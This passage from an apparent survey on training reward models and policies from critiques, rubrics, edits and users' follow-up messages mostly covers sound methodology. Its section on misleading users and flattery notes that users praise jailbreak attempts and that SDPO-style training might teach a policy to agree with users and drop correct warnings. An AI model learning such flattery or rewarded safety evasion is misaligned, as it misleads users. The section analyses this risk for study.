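Training one grader simply to copy human critiques made it worse than no training, but in Ye and Benton's experiments, copying the expert's full critiques worked best. The results may differ because their expert, Claude Opus, wrote out detailed reasoning, while the human critiques were the brief reasons in HelpSteer3. From a brief reason, a grader may learn what mattered but not how to judge.

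EnGRICH improves on the reward for right choices alone by about three points. A policy trained with the EnGRICH grader scored 87.1% on a test of following instructions, compared with 83.7% with the choice-only grader and 84.8% before training. Some of the gain may come from the stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max. Results improved as Li and colleagues added more human critiques, but each critique also came with another list of key points from Qwen3.7-Max, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from people.

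### A rubric line that misjudges an answer

Rubrics apply criticism to new cases quickly, which also makes them risky. A language model might turn the nurse's complaint about answer A into the rule "An answer about medicines loses three points if it does not warn people with weak kidneys."

Another user asks how to store medicine Q. Answer C says in one sentence to keep the tablets dry and below 25 degrees. Answer D gives the same advice and adds a paragraph about kidneys. The grader scores C one point higher without the new line because C is brief, but scores D two points higher with it, although the nurse would prefer C. A policy trained on these scores would learn to discuss kidneys whenever a user mentioned a medicine.

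The same line can also be too narrow. Suppose medicine R is dangerous for people with liver disease. An answer about R that warns about kidneys but not the liver would lose no points, although the nurse would object just as strongly. The nurse's two sentences could support a rule about this pair of medicines, all medicines that affect the kidneys, or any missing safety warning. Written criticism rules out many explanations that a bare choice leaves open, such as length or layout, but critics rarely say how widely it applies.

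Over-generalisation means applying feedback where the person who gave it would not want it. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) measured it in *RLVF* using 100 pieces of feedback, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. They wrote half of these, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. They then checked how much a small language model's behaviour changed on requests where the feedback applied and on requests where it did not.

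Their own method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into training data:

1. GPT-4 invents requests to which the feedback applies. It also invents near misses, which look related but should not change.
2. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing dataset.
3. The model answers everything, then revises only its answers to the requests where the feedback applies.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers there, and to keep giving its original answers to all the other requests.

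The feedback about the kidney warning would apply to a question about taking P with Q, but not to the similar question about storage.

| Method | Change where the feedback applied | Change where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but reason first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tune on the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers to other requests | 0.37 | 0.13 |
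| Train on revised against original answers only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

A perfect method would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second. Putting the feedback in the prompt, as a rubric does, produced the most wanted change but also a great deal of unwanted change, even though the prompt included an instruction to apply the feedback only where relevant. Having the model think about relevance first halved the unwanted change but also removed much of the wanted change. C3PO had the best balance. Training on preferences without the near misses and unrelated requests did worst, producing more unwanted change than wanted change.

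Stephan and colleagues trained a policy, not a grader, so their results may not apply to graders. Near misses would still be an easy way to check a rubric. Before using the kidney line, a developer could have a language model write ten questions about medicines that should be answered without a kidney warning, then see whether the grader penalised good answers to them. These questions would still depend on the model's guess about where the nurse's rule ends. Asking the nurse to compare answers C and D would show whether the rule covers storage questions.

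### Writing the limits into the rubric

A rubric line can also include its own limits. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) gives each criterion a condition for applying it, the concern itself, a boundary that separates it from similar criteria, and examples. The kidney line might become: "When a user asks about combining medicines and one of them can harm weak kidneys, the answer should warn about it. This does not apply to questions about storage or price."

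The method learns such criteria from comments that reviewers attach to particular passages. A language model drafts a rubric from past comments, then uses it to predict what the reviewer wrote about other passages, recording which criteria it used for each prediction. When a prediction is wrong, a second model can use this record to find the criterion responsible and split it, narrow it or add a missing one. The process runs for ten rounds.

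An AI judge scored how well the predicted comments matched the real ones, from 0 to 10, on nine kinds of text. The average was 2.9 without a rubric, 4.7 with the first draft of the rubric and 4.9 after refinement. In a task about medical chats, the first draft raised the score only from 6.6 to 6.7, but refinement raised it to 7.3. Language models wrote most of the comments in this study, including the medical ones. Human comments appear in only two of the nine tasks. There, the full method raised the score from 8.0 to 8.7 for essays and from 3.0 to 3.4 for research proposals, though the gain for proposals is no larger than the variation between runs.

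Refinement was better at finding missing criteria than at limiting broad ones. Yoshida and colleagues compared the learned rubrics with experts' own rubrics in six fields. Coverage of the experts' criteria rose by 1.2 points out of 10, but the score for avoiding excessive or inappropriate criteria fell by 0.2, and by 1.1 in cybersecurity. Giving each criterion a boundary therefore did not reliably keep the rubrics from being too demanding.

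*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) improves rubrics by testing them on synthetic pairs of answers. Policies trained with the improved rubrics on everyday conversations also did better on 1,000 difficult healthcare conversations, which GPT-4.1 graded against criteria written by physicians. This is some evidence that better criteria can transfer to a specialised subject even when none of the training conversations are about that subject.

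### Reward models that read the criterion

A developer can also give the reward model a different criterion for each request. The carer's preference, for example, depended on who was asking. Given a criterion along with the question and answer, a reward model could score answer B higher for "suitable for somebody frail" and answer A higher for "quick reassurance for a healthy adult".

In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on 248,000 ordinary comparisons and 69,000 comparisons with a written criterion. GPT-4o wrote each criterion to favour one of the two outputs, and other models checked that the label fitted the criterion. Training used the Bradley–Terry formula, with the criterion as an extra input to the score.

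The researchers tested the model on 3,725 pairs of texts, images, videos, sounds and 3D objects. People had written criteria for these pairs and judged which output met each criterion better, or whether the two were tied. The model was right 65.4% of the time, compared with 58.7% when the researchers left out the training data with written criteria. The gap was larger for text alone, at 75.3% against 54.9%. Before any of this training, the model had scored 61.4% on text, so training on ordinary comparisons alone had made it worse at following a stated criterion there, presumably because it learned one fixed idea of a good answer.

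Without special training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 66.5% on the tasks it could attempt. Current models are far more capable, so following a criterion may no longer require a purpose-built reward model. The test was also tidier than real labelling, because Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the examples for having invalid criteria and then another 15% because the labellers disagreed.

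With this approach, whoever supplies the criterion has to decide when it applies. The approach works if the carer writes a separate criterion for each kind of user. But if the developer attaches the kidney line to every question about medicines, the model will apply it as given and prefer answer D.

### Correcting what the model has inferred

People may find it easier to correct a statement about their preferences than to write one. *From Weights to Words* describes a system that puts a preference model's inferences into ordinary language and lets the person edit them:

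1. A language model reads pairs of options from one domain, such as films, and writes reasons for choosing each option. It condenses these into about ten dimensions, such as emotional depth or action.
2. The system finds the direction in the preference model's internal representation that corresponds to each dimension. The model may then explain a person's choices only by these dimensions, and not by the thousands of other ways in which two options differ.
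3. After each choice, the person sees three statements about what the choice seems to reveal, for instance that they love suspense.
4. The person edits the statements. In one version they keep or remove each statement. In another, they can move it along a five-point scale, which for films runs from "prefer to skip" to "love".
5. The edits become a starting estimate of what the person cares about, and the model adjusts that estimate to fit the choices.

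The researchers tested the system on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. Each person made 20 choices, and they measured how well the model predicted choices it had not been given.

| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions, compared with arbitrary ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Keeping or removing statements, compared with no editing | +4.5 points | -0.7 points |
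| Moving statements along the scale, compared with no editing | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The largest improvement came from the named dimensions, which needed no extra work from the participants. Editing usually added a few more points. Its advantage was largest after only a few choices and shrank as choices accumulated, so more comparisons could provide much of the same benefit. The study does not separate the time spent editing from the time spent choosing, so it can't show which is quicker.

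Chatbot answers may be harder to describe in this way. Ten or fifteen dimensions captured 14% to 17% of the variation between dilemmas, films or wines, but only 6% of the variation between chatbot answers. Nobody has yet tested the editing with people judging chatbot answers. For the medicine question, the system might show a statement that the nurse likes long answers, which the nurse could delete. But if no dimension stood for safety warnings, the nurse could not add a statement about them, even though they were what mattered for this question.

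People's approval did not reliably show whether their edits had worked. Participants who kept or removed statements about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to the unedited one, and rated its predictions as more accurate. Yet this was the only case where editing did not improve the predictions at all. Some participants may have been agreeing with statements that merely sounded plausible, as people did in Wu's experiment when they defended answers they had rejected. A developer who lets labellers edit a reward model should therefore set aside some of the labellers' choices and check that the edited model predicts those choices better than the unedited one.

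## Training directly on corrections and follow-up messages

A developer can also use the nurse's criticism of answer A without writing a rubric or training a grader. A language model rewrites the answer to include the missing kidney warning, and the developer trains the policy on the new version. This method doesn't use a reward model to predict how the nurse would judge other answers, so the policy can't exploit errors in those predictions. But the policy learns only from answers that somebody has criticised or corrected, and it also learns any mistakes in the rewrites.

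### Criticise, revise and imitate

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call this imitation learning from language feedback. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using models from the GPT-3 family:

1. A model writes a summary, and a labeller describes its most important shortcoming.
2. The model reads the criticism and writes five revisions.
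3. The same model says whether each revision is an improvement that takes up the criticism. The researchers keep the revision with the highest average probability of "yes" across five wordings of the question.
4. Fine-tuning makes GPT-3 more likely to write the chosen revision when it sees only the post. It has to learn to write the better summary without the criticism.

After training on 5,000 revisions, the model's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time. Training on the unrevised summaries gave 27.3%, and training on summaries the labellers wrote themselves gave 28.9%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain much of the differences.

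The same labellers had also made ordinary comparisons. A reward model trained on these comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries from an existing model. Its picks were better than the summaries from any of the fine-tuned models, but this method required generating 64 summaries each time. When the reward model picked from 64 summaries by the model trained on revisions, the win rate reached 50.8%, level with the human writers. Comparisons alone were therefore more effective than criticism alone, but adding criticism improved the results.

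Even the chosen revisions fixed the labeller's main complaint only 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% when the model tried to improve the summary without seeing the criticism. In a simpler test, only the largest GPT-3 models could remove particular words with any regularity when instructed to. That limit no longer applies, and later studies use much smaller models to write revisions.

### What an edit adds to a comparison

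A person can also correct the text directly. If the nurse adds one sentence about weak kidneys to answer A, the developer has two versions that differ only in that sentence. The edit rules out most of the explanations for the nurse's preference that the choice between A and B left open. It also supplies a better answer, whereas both answers in a comparison may be poor.

A developer can train a model to imitate the edited text, train it to prefer the edited text to the original, or score the original by how few changes the user made. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses algorithms for learning from edits. None of these algorithms can recover what the editor didn't know or didn't check.

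In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released written criticism of 81,642 answers and human edits of 14,461. Three to five labellers criticised each answer in 50 to 250 words, and a separate group edited the answers to address the criticism. Early on, editors often ignored the criticism and changed what they disliked. These edits shortened answers by an average of 122 characters, while good edits lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest the poor edits shortened answers because deleting is easier than writing.

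A model trained to imitate the edits returned the answer unchanged about 30% of the time. Edited answers keep most of the original wording, so copying the original already comes close to the right text. The researchers stopped this by adding a reward model to the correction-based method. They trained the reward model to rank good edits above bad or missing ones, then trained the editing model to score well on it.

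They also trained an editing model on the same edits without the criticism. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests graded by a language model, answers scored 85.0 before editing, 86.4 after editing with criticism and 84.5 after editing without it. On the easier requests in AlpacaEval, editing without criticism scored higher than editing with it, 67.4 to 64.4. Criticism seems to help with difficult requests, but the advantage barely exceeds the margin of error.

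The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on about 22,000 of its own answers, which AI had criticized and edited. Its Arena Hard score rose from 85.0 to 88.4. Some of this gain may have come from selection, because the system edited several drafts of each answer and a reward model chose the best.

### Corrections in ordinary conversations

Users write corrections every day without being paid. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. After the opening message, about 36% of users' messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback. Fewer than 2% contained praise.

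The researchers had a small Llama model revise each answer using the feedback, then trained it to prefer the revision to the original. An AI judge estimated how often users would prefer the model's answers to ChatGPT's. This win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0% with training. When the model rewrote answers without seeing the feedback, training on the rewrites still raised the win rate to 46.3%, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on what users had said.

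The researchers also filtered the revisions, discarding any that an existing reward model scored below the original and applying further quality checks. Without these filters, the gain fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* lists the quality of such filters as one of the main challenges for training on language.

### Judging an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from conversations without writing revisions or using a reward model. They call it self-distillation policy optimisation, or SDPO:

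1. The developer takes an answer and the user's next message from a conversation.
2. The policy reads the conversation up to that answer, with the user's next message added as a hint. It calculates how probable each word of the old answer is now.
3. The developer compares these probabilities with the ones the policy gives without the hint.
4. Training makes a word more likely if the hint raised its probability, and less likely if the hint lowered it.

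The signal for each word, or piece of a word, is:

signal = log(probability with the next message in view / probability without it)

In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer about whether water is wet. The model says yes but adds a needless explanation, and the user complains. Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.70 to 0.77 and lowers the probability of the comma that starts the explanation from 0.60 to 0.06, giving signals of about +0.1 and -2.3. Training then keeps the "YES" and discourages the explanation, whereas an ordinary label would mark the whole answer as bad.

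Over many answers, this moves the policy towards what it would have said with the next message in view. The objective is to minimise:

loss = [sum over the words of KL(policy without the message, policy with it)]

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Each update holds the policy with the message fixed and changes only the policy without it.

The researchers trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. These conversations included about 50,000 answers that were followed by another user message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so each policy learned from another model's output. The table shows results for two open models, along with two of the controls.

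| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Following instructions | Hard maths and coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| SDPO on selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| SDPO on random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| SDPO on selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
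| Imitating the logged answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |

Most of the gains are modest. Two versions of another open model, Olmo3-7B, improved by only 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. The last row shows that SDPO does not work by copying ChatGPT's old answers, since copying them made the model much worse. Training on random conversations produced smaller gains and slightly lower scores in mathematics and coding, so selecting conversations with feedback still helps.

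Kleine Buening and colleagues also looked at cases where the user's next message is irrelevant. If a user asks for an email and then for 27 times 4, the training signal for the email is close to zero. They checked this by inspecting examples. A stronger control would repeat the training with each user's follow-up message replaced by another user's, to measure how much of the gain depends on what users said.

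Interpreting a reply before training on it might also help. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) applies a similar method to AI agents that work in many steps. The agents did 4.5 points worse when the hint contained only the immediate result of each action than when it also included the final outcome and a written diagnosis. Most of the benefit came from the diagnosis. However, these agents learned from results in their environment rather than from users' messages, which may be easier to interpret.

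### Reading replies to coding assistants as verdicts

Alibaba's Qwen Team used a simpler signal in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). They collected 125,528 records of the company's senior software engineers working with a coding assistant. A language model classified each engineer's reply as approving the assistant's previous work, rejecting it, or giving no clear verdict. Accepting the result and asking for a new feature counted as implicit approval, and describing the same requirement again counted as implicit rejection.

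The model had to quote words from the reply as evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt. After the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. More than half the complaints were about faulty execution, and roughly a fifth were about misunderstandings.

The team used these verdicts to train the policy directly on each stretch of work between two user messages. They didn't train a reward model because they expected the policy to learn to exploit it. Training raised the probability of approved work and lowered that of rejected work, relative to the starting model. For neutral work, the policy simply learned to imitate it.

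Compared with imitating all the logged work, this raised the share of solved problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 54.2% to 59.8%, and the score on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. Training the model to avoid rejected work was important, since the average on three software benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2% when the team left that work out and imitated everything else. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, had warned that methods which learn only from approved outputs waste useful information in the others.

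The method uses only the verdict and ignores what the engineer said was wrong. The results therefore show that replies contain a useful signal, but they don't show that the wording adds anything beyond a thumbs up or down.

### A changed wish or a mistake

A follow-up request does not always mean that the answer was bad. After hearing that medicine Q is safe, a user might ask whether it is safe for their grandmother. If training treats this as a correction, the policy may start adding advice for elderly people to every answer about Q.

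Researchers disagree on what counts as feedback, even in the same collection of conversations. *WildReward* (2026) classed about 17% of 10,000 follow-ups in WildChat as negative and 82% as neutral. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-ups, or 92%. They counted rephrased requests and requests for more detail as negative feedback, so asking for labels on a chart would count as negative.

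Liu and colleagues tested whether a user's follow-up message helps a model improve an answer the user was unhappy with. GPT-4o-mini rewrote such answers, sometimes using the follow-up message and sometimes using only the original request, and a reward model compared the two versions. The version that used the follow-up won 48% of the time when the reward model scored both versions against the request and the follow-up together, so the feedback gave no advantage. It won 19% of the time when the reward model used the original request alone, because the feedback had made the answer a worse match for what the user first asked.

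The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 rewrites of each kind from two collections of conversations. Using the feedback improved scores in three of four cases on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by people. On WildBench, which contains longer requests from real users, it lowered scores in all four cases, once from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

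Jin and colleagues found that feedback improved training, but they filtered the revisions and gave the model a summary of each user's tastes. SDPO does neither. In one of its examples, a user asks for a more formal version of a work email, and the training signal strongly penalizes "Hey" and "Quick". The SDPO researchers expect training to make future work emails more formal, which would be a mistake if the user wanted formality only for this email's recipient.

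SDPO can follow a lasting change in a user's preferences. In one experiment, a simulated user preferred short, casual answers for 250 exchanges and then the opposite, and the policy soon reversed its style. The experiment didn't test whether the policy can recognise a preference that applies only once.

### Errors that users do not notice

Users correct only the mistakes they notice. The student would probably thank the chatbot for answer A or change the subject, without mentioning the missing kidney warning. Engineers are more likely to notice mistakes, because faulty code often fails when they run it.

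None of these studies measured how many errors users missed. Jin and colleagues came closest to avoiding missed errors by using mathematics problems for which people had already marked the wrong steps. Simulated users pointed to an error without correcting it, and training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. But these users knew where the errors were, so the result shows what training can achieve when somebody notices the mistake.

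If a user doesn't correct an error, training could even reinforce it. Kleine Buening and colleagues occasionally saw a weak positive signal when users changed the subject, especially on words the model had been unsure about, which may be the words that are wrong. A developer could check this by planting known errors in answers, adding unrelated follow-ups and calculating the signal on the false words.

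### Misleading users and flattery

Some users reward behaviour that the developer wants to prevent. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random requests in both of their collections. In the collection where people mainly came to test chatbots, many praised answers followed attempts to get around safety rules. Users sometimes encouraged the model to go further. *WildReward* also describes users who complain when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request.

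Such feedback may be rare among professional users. The Qwen Team's judge rated 98.9% of the engineers' evaluations as reasonable and classified about 0.8% of the negative ones as blaming the assistant unfairly. These figures depend on the judge's interpretation, and the engineers had little reason to sabotage a tool they used at work. A public chatbot would attract a different mix of users.

Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO cannot distinguish honest feedback from manipulation, but they did not measure the effect of hostile users. SDPO also learns quickly, which could make the problem worse. With simulated users, the trained policy matched a user's preferred style better than the original did more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. If a developer applied updates from individual users to a shared model, a small group could change its behavior for everyone else.

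The researchers prove that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO maximises the user's satisfaction in the conversation. But a user who wrongly believes that Q never affects the kidneys may be more satisfied without the warning. The policy might then learn to agree with users instead of informing them, even if nobody has bad intentions.

The evidence on this is indirect. Qwen3-8B scored 36.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, before SDPO and 36.5% after. That suggests no general loss of truthfulness, but the test does not involve a user who objects to a correct answer. In another experiment, the policy learned to leave out compliments and other filler that a simulated user disliked. The method can therefore reduce flattery when the user dislikes it, but this is little evidence about users who enjoy it.

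A developer could test this directly without any training. They could take correct medical answers that include a warning, add replies from users who wrongly insist that the warning is false, and calculate the SDPO signal on the warning. A strongly negative signal would mean that training on such replies would teach the policy to drop correct warnings.

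## Whether richer feedback is worth the labeller's time

A labeller who needs a minute for a comparison can make sixty in an hour. If an interactive judgement takes five minutes, because the labeller questions the model or reads a critique first, they can make only twelve. The dialogues that Blair and colleagues tested took even longer, about 16 minutes. Whether twelve interactive judgements are worth more than sixty comparisons depends on how accurate each kind is, and on whether labellers tend to make the same mistakes.

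### Five quick votes against one careful judgement

Suppose a single comparison picks the truly better answer 70% of the time, and an interactive judgement does so 82% of the time. For the price of one interactive judgement, five people can compare the same pair and the developer can keep the majority's choice. If p is the accuracy of one comparison and people make their mistakes independently, then:

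P(majority right) = 10 × p^3 × (1-p)^2 + 5 × p^4 × (1-p) + p^5

The three terms cover three, four and five correct votes. When p is 0.7, they add up to 83.7%, so the five quick votes are slightly better.

Now suppose labellers share a misconception, for instance that an ordinary headache pill cannot harm anybody. On a fifth of the pairs, this misconception leads everyone who makes a quick comparison to choose wrongly. On the other pairs, each person is right 87.5% of the time, so a single comparison is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority is then right on 98.4% of the unaffected pairs and none of the affected ones, or 78.7% overall. Adding voters cannot raise this above 80%.

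The interactive judgement is now more accurate than the votes, provided that the conversation corrects the misconception. Its 82% accuracy could come from being right on 90% of the ordinary pairs and on half of the pairs the misconception affects. If the conversation left the misconception uncorrected, accuracy would be 72%, and the votes would again be more accurate.

| What the developer collects for one pair | Independent mistakes | Misconception on a fifth of pairs |
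|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of five comparisons | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| Majority of very many comparisons | Almost 100% | 80% |
| One interactive judgement | 82% | 82% if it corrects half of these errors, 72% if none |

If the interactive judgement stays right 82% of the time, the result reverses when the misconception affects about 14% of pairs. The result also depends on how long the judgement takes. If it took three minutes, it would replace three votes, which are right at most 78.4% of the time in these two examples, so the interactive judgement would be more accurate in both.

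A developer can't tell from agreement alone whether labellers are making independent mistakes or share a misconception. With independent mistakes, all five labellers agree on about 17% of pairs, and only about 1% of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. With the shared misconception, they agree on 61% of pairs, and a third of those verdicts are wrong. But easy pairs also produce high agreement. An expert could tell a shared error from an easy question by checking a few dozen unanimous verdicts.

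A developer would usually do better to label five pairs once each than to vote five times on one pair, because a reward model can average out random mistakes across different pairs. At 70% accuracy, the five separate labels carry 0.59 bits in total, compared with 0.36 for the voted label and 0.32 for the interactive one. If mistakes are independent, the interactive judgement would have to be right about 92% of the time to match the five labels. This calculation counts only the verdict, but a written reason can also teach a grader how to judge, which is how Ye and Benton managed with fewer expert samples.

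### Ratings against comparisons in practice

Few experiments have compared different kinds of feedback from real people within a single study. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked students to judge machine translations of TED talks from German into English. Sixteen students scored 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen others saw the same translations as 400 pairs and chose the better one in each. The study did not equalise the time the two groups spent.

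The researchers measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Raters agreed with each other about equally whether they gave scores (0.231) or compared pairs (0.239). People who compared pairs were more consistent with their own earlier judgements, but with so few raters this could be chance. Putting everyone's scores on a common scale raised agreement to 0.282, a correction that can't be applied to comparisons.

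Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, later gave the figures as 0.51 for scores and 0.39 for comparisons, and said it is false that comparisons are easier to judge. Those figures come from the raters left after the original researchers dropped the inconsistent ones, keeping eight of the sixteen who gave scores and only five of the fourteen who compared pairs. With all the raters included, scores and comparisons tie.

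Scores trained better models than comparisons did. A reward model trained on scores correlated better with an independent measure of translation quality than one trained on comparisons (0.22 against 0.13). The translation system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with scores and to 27.8 with comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues found nearly the same gap when they replaced the students with simulated feedback, so the students' reliability probably explains little of it. A five-point score gives more information about each translation than a choice does. But collecting more ratings is not enough on its own. An earlier project collected 148,000 star ratings of translated product titles from users of a shopping site, and the results were disappointing, which the researchers blamed on unreliable ratings.

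Whether rating or comparing is quicker depends on the task. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), twenty people judged clips of simulated robots for half an hour with each method, making about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Since each comparison covers two clips, they got through more clips per minute when comparing. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judging computer-generated gestures finished each page about six seconds faster with comparisons than with a rating scale, and agreed with each other more.

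Comparing methods on an equal number of judgements can therefore hide a difference in effort. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, counted one rating as equal to one comparison, although a comparison requires watching two clips. Their rating method still matched or beat three comparison methods on six simulated robot tasks, but a program supplied all the feedback in those tests. When eight people gave ratings, the researchers compared their method only with another rating method.

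### Many kinds of feedback under one design

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, built a labelling platform for five kinds of feedback on robots, games and simulated driving:

- comparisons of two clips
- comparisons on separate attributes, such as speed and stride length
- ratings of single clips
- boxes drawn around important objects
- marks on the decisive moments of a clip

About 100 paid crowdworkers with no background in robotics supplied the labels. The large experiments used only ordinary comparisons, so they did not compare kinds of feedback at equal cost, although the setting looks ideal for it. A smaller experiment showed that attribute feedback can train a walking robot to change its speed or posture on request, which a single overall preference cannot specify. It did not test whether the extra judgements were worth the labellers' time.

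The experiments show that the accuracy of plain comparisons depends on how carefully they are collected. In a driving task, the researchers gave one group of workers only a description of the task and gave a second group five worked examples as well. A third group got both, and the researchers also discarded labels from workers who did badly on pairs that experts had already judged. Each step improved accuracy, and the last brought agreement with experts to 98%. A developer should collect comparisons with similar care before concluding that a richer method is more accurate.

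Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, went furthest in comparing kinds of feedback, but involved no people. Their program generated six kinds across ten simulated tasks:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections of flawed behaviour
- descriptions, each of which gives a value to a group of similar situations and actions
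- comparisons between two such groups

The two descriptive kinds of feedback generally trained the best policies, though demonstrations did better on one swimming task. Descriptions were also the most robust when the researchers added noise. Averaging the reward models from all six kinds matched the best single kind on one task but did no better than the average single kind on another, so different sources of feedback do not automatically correct each other's errors.

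Each kind of feedback had 10,000 examples, which is a fair comparison when a program provides them. For people, giving 10,000 demonstrations of a robot running would take far more time than making 10,000 choices between clips. It is hard to imagine a person accurately scoring a whole cluster of joint angles and motor commands, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions would be difficult to collect.

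### Why simulated labellers flatter rich feedback

A simulated labeller is usually a short program that reads the true reward and calculates the right response. It can describe a cluster as easily and accurately as it compares two clips. People usually find more informative feedback harder to give, so they take longer and make more mistakes. A simulation that leaves this out counts the benefits of richer feedback but not the extra time and mistakes.

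In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that demonstrations gave the system more information than comparisons when simulated people had a high β (the reliability number from the formula for choices), and less when β was low. So a simulation with near-perfect labellers can rank kinds of feedback in the opposite order from the one that real labellers would produce.

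Assuming too high a β also gives the labeller's mistakes too much weight. Suppose a system starts with even odds that A is one point better or one point worse than B, and the labeller wrongly chooses B. A β of 0.5 moves the odds to 1.6 to 1 in favour of the wrong conclusion, while a β of 2 moves them to 7.4 to 1. Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β separately for each kind of feedback, by first asking people to give feedback on a task with a known reward. Without a good estimate, guessing too low does less harm than guessing too high.

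Researchers have made simulated labellers more lifelike. *B-Pref* (2021) describes programs that sometimes flip their answer to imitate a mistake, or give extra weight to the end of a clip as a forgetful viewer might. Simulated and real labellers still disagree, and *Preference Transformer* (2023) warns that tests with simulated labellers can mislead. A review cited by Kharyal and colleagues reports that researchers tested fewer than half of the preference-learning methods proposed between 2012 and 2024 on people other than themselves.

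Simulation can also underestimate how useful human feedback is. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, human comparisons usually ranged from half as useful as a program's to equally useful. On one task they were clearly more useful, apparently because people were instructed to favour a robot that stood upright, which the program's reward did not include. In Uni-RLHF, policies trained on crowdworkers' labels scored 33.5 at the Atari game Breakout, compared with 3.0 for policies trained on a program's labels. The main danger of simulation is that it may rank kinds of feedback wrongly, because the program's errors do not increase as questions get harder.

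Using a language model as the labeller does not solve this yet. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) cites a test of 45 models in which even strong ones could not simulate groups of people reliably. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tests whether a model can reproduce particular people's judgements when shown examples of their earlier ones. Accuracy rose from 0.452 to 0.480 on harmlessness and from 0.496 to 0.510 on helpfulness, where random choice would score 0.333.

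### Using interaction only where it pays

Developers could collect quick comparisons on most pairs and use interactive feedback for the rest. This would not help in the misconception example if they selected those pairs by disagreement, the natural criterion. If two people compared each pair and an interactive judgement settled their disagreements, no misconception pair would get an interactive judgement, because everybody agrees on those pairs.

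Choosing pairs for interactive judgement by subject works better. Suppose a list of risky topics, such as drug interactions, flags three-quarters of the misconception pairs and a tenth of the others. The flagged pairs then get an interactive judgement, and the rest get three votes.

| Scheme, with a misconception on a fifth of pairs | Minutes per pair | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Five votes on every pair | 5.0 | 78.7% |
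| Interaction on every pair | 5.0 | 82.0% |
| Two votes, then interaction if they differ | 2.9 | 77.0% |
| Interaction on flagged topics, three votes elsewhere | 3.5 | 83.6% |

The mixed scheme is the most accurate and takes less of the labeller's time than using interaction everywhere. It requires knowing roughly where people go wrong, which a developer could learn by having experts check a random sample of confident, unanimous labels.

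The published evidence on routing mostly concerns a different split, between AI labellers and people. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the AI's likely mistakes:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and look at how strongly it agrees with each one.
3. Where the reward model clearly contradicts a label, they reverse it. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
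4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that the old reward model agreed with most. The cycle then repeats.

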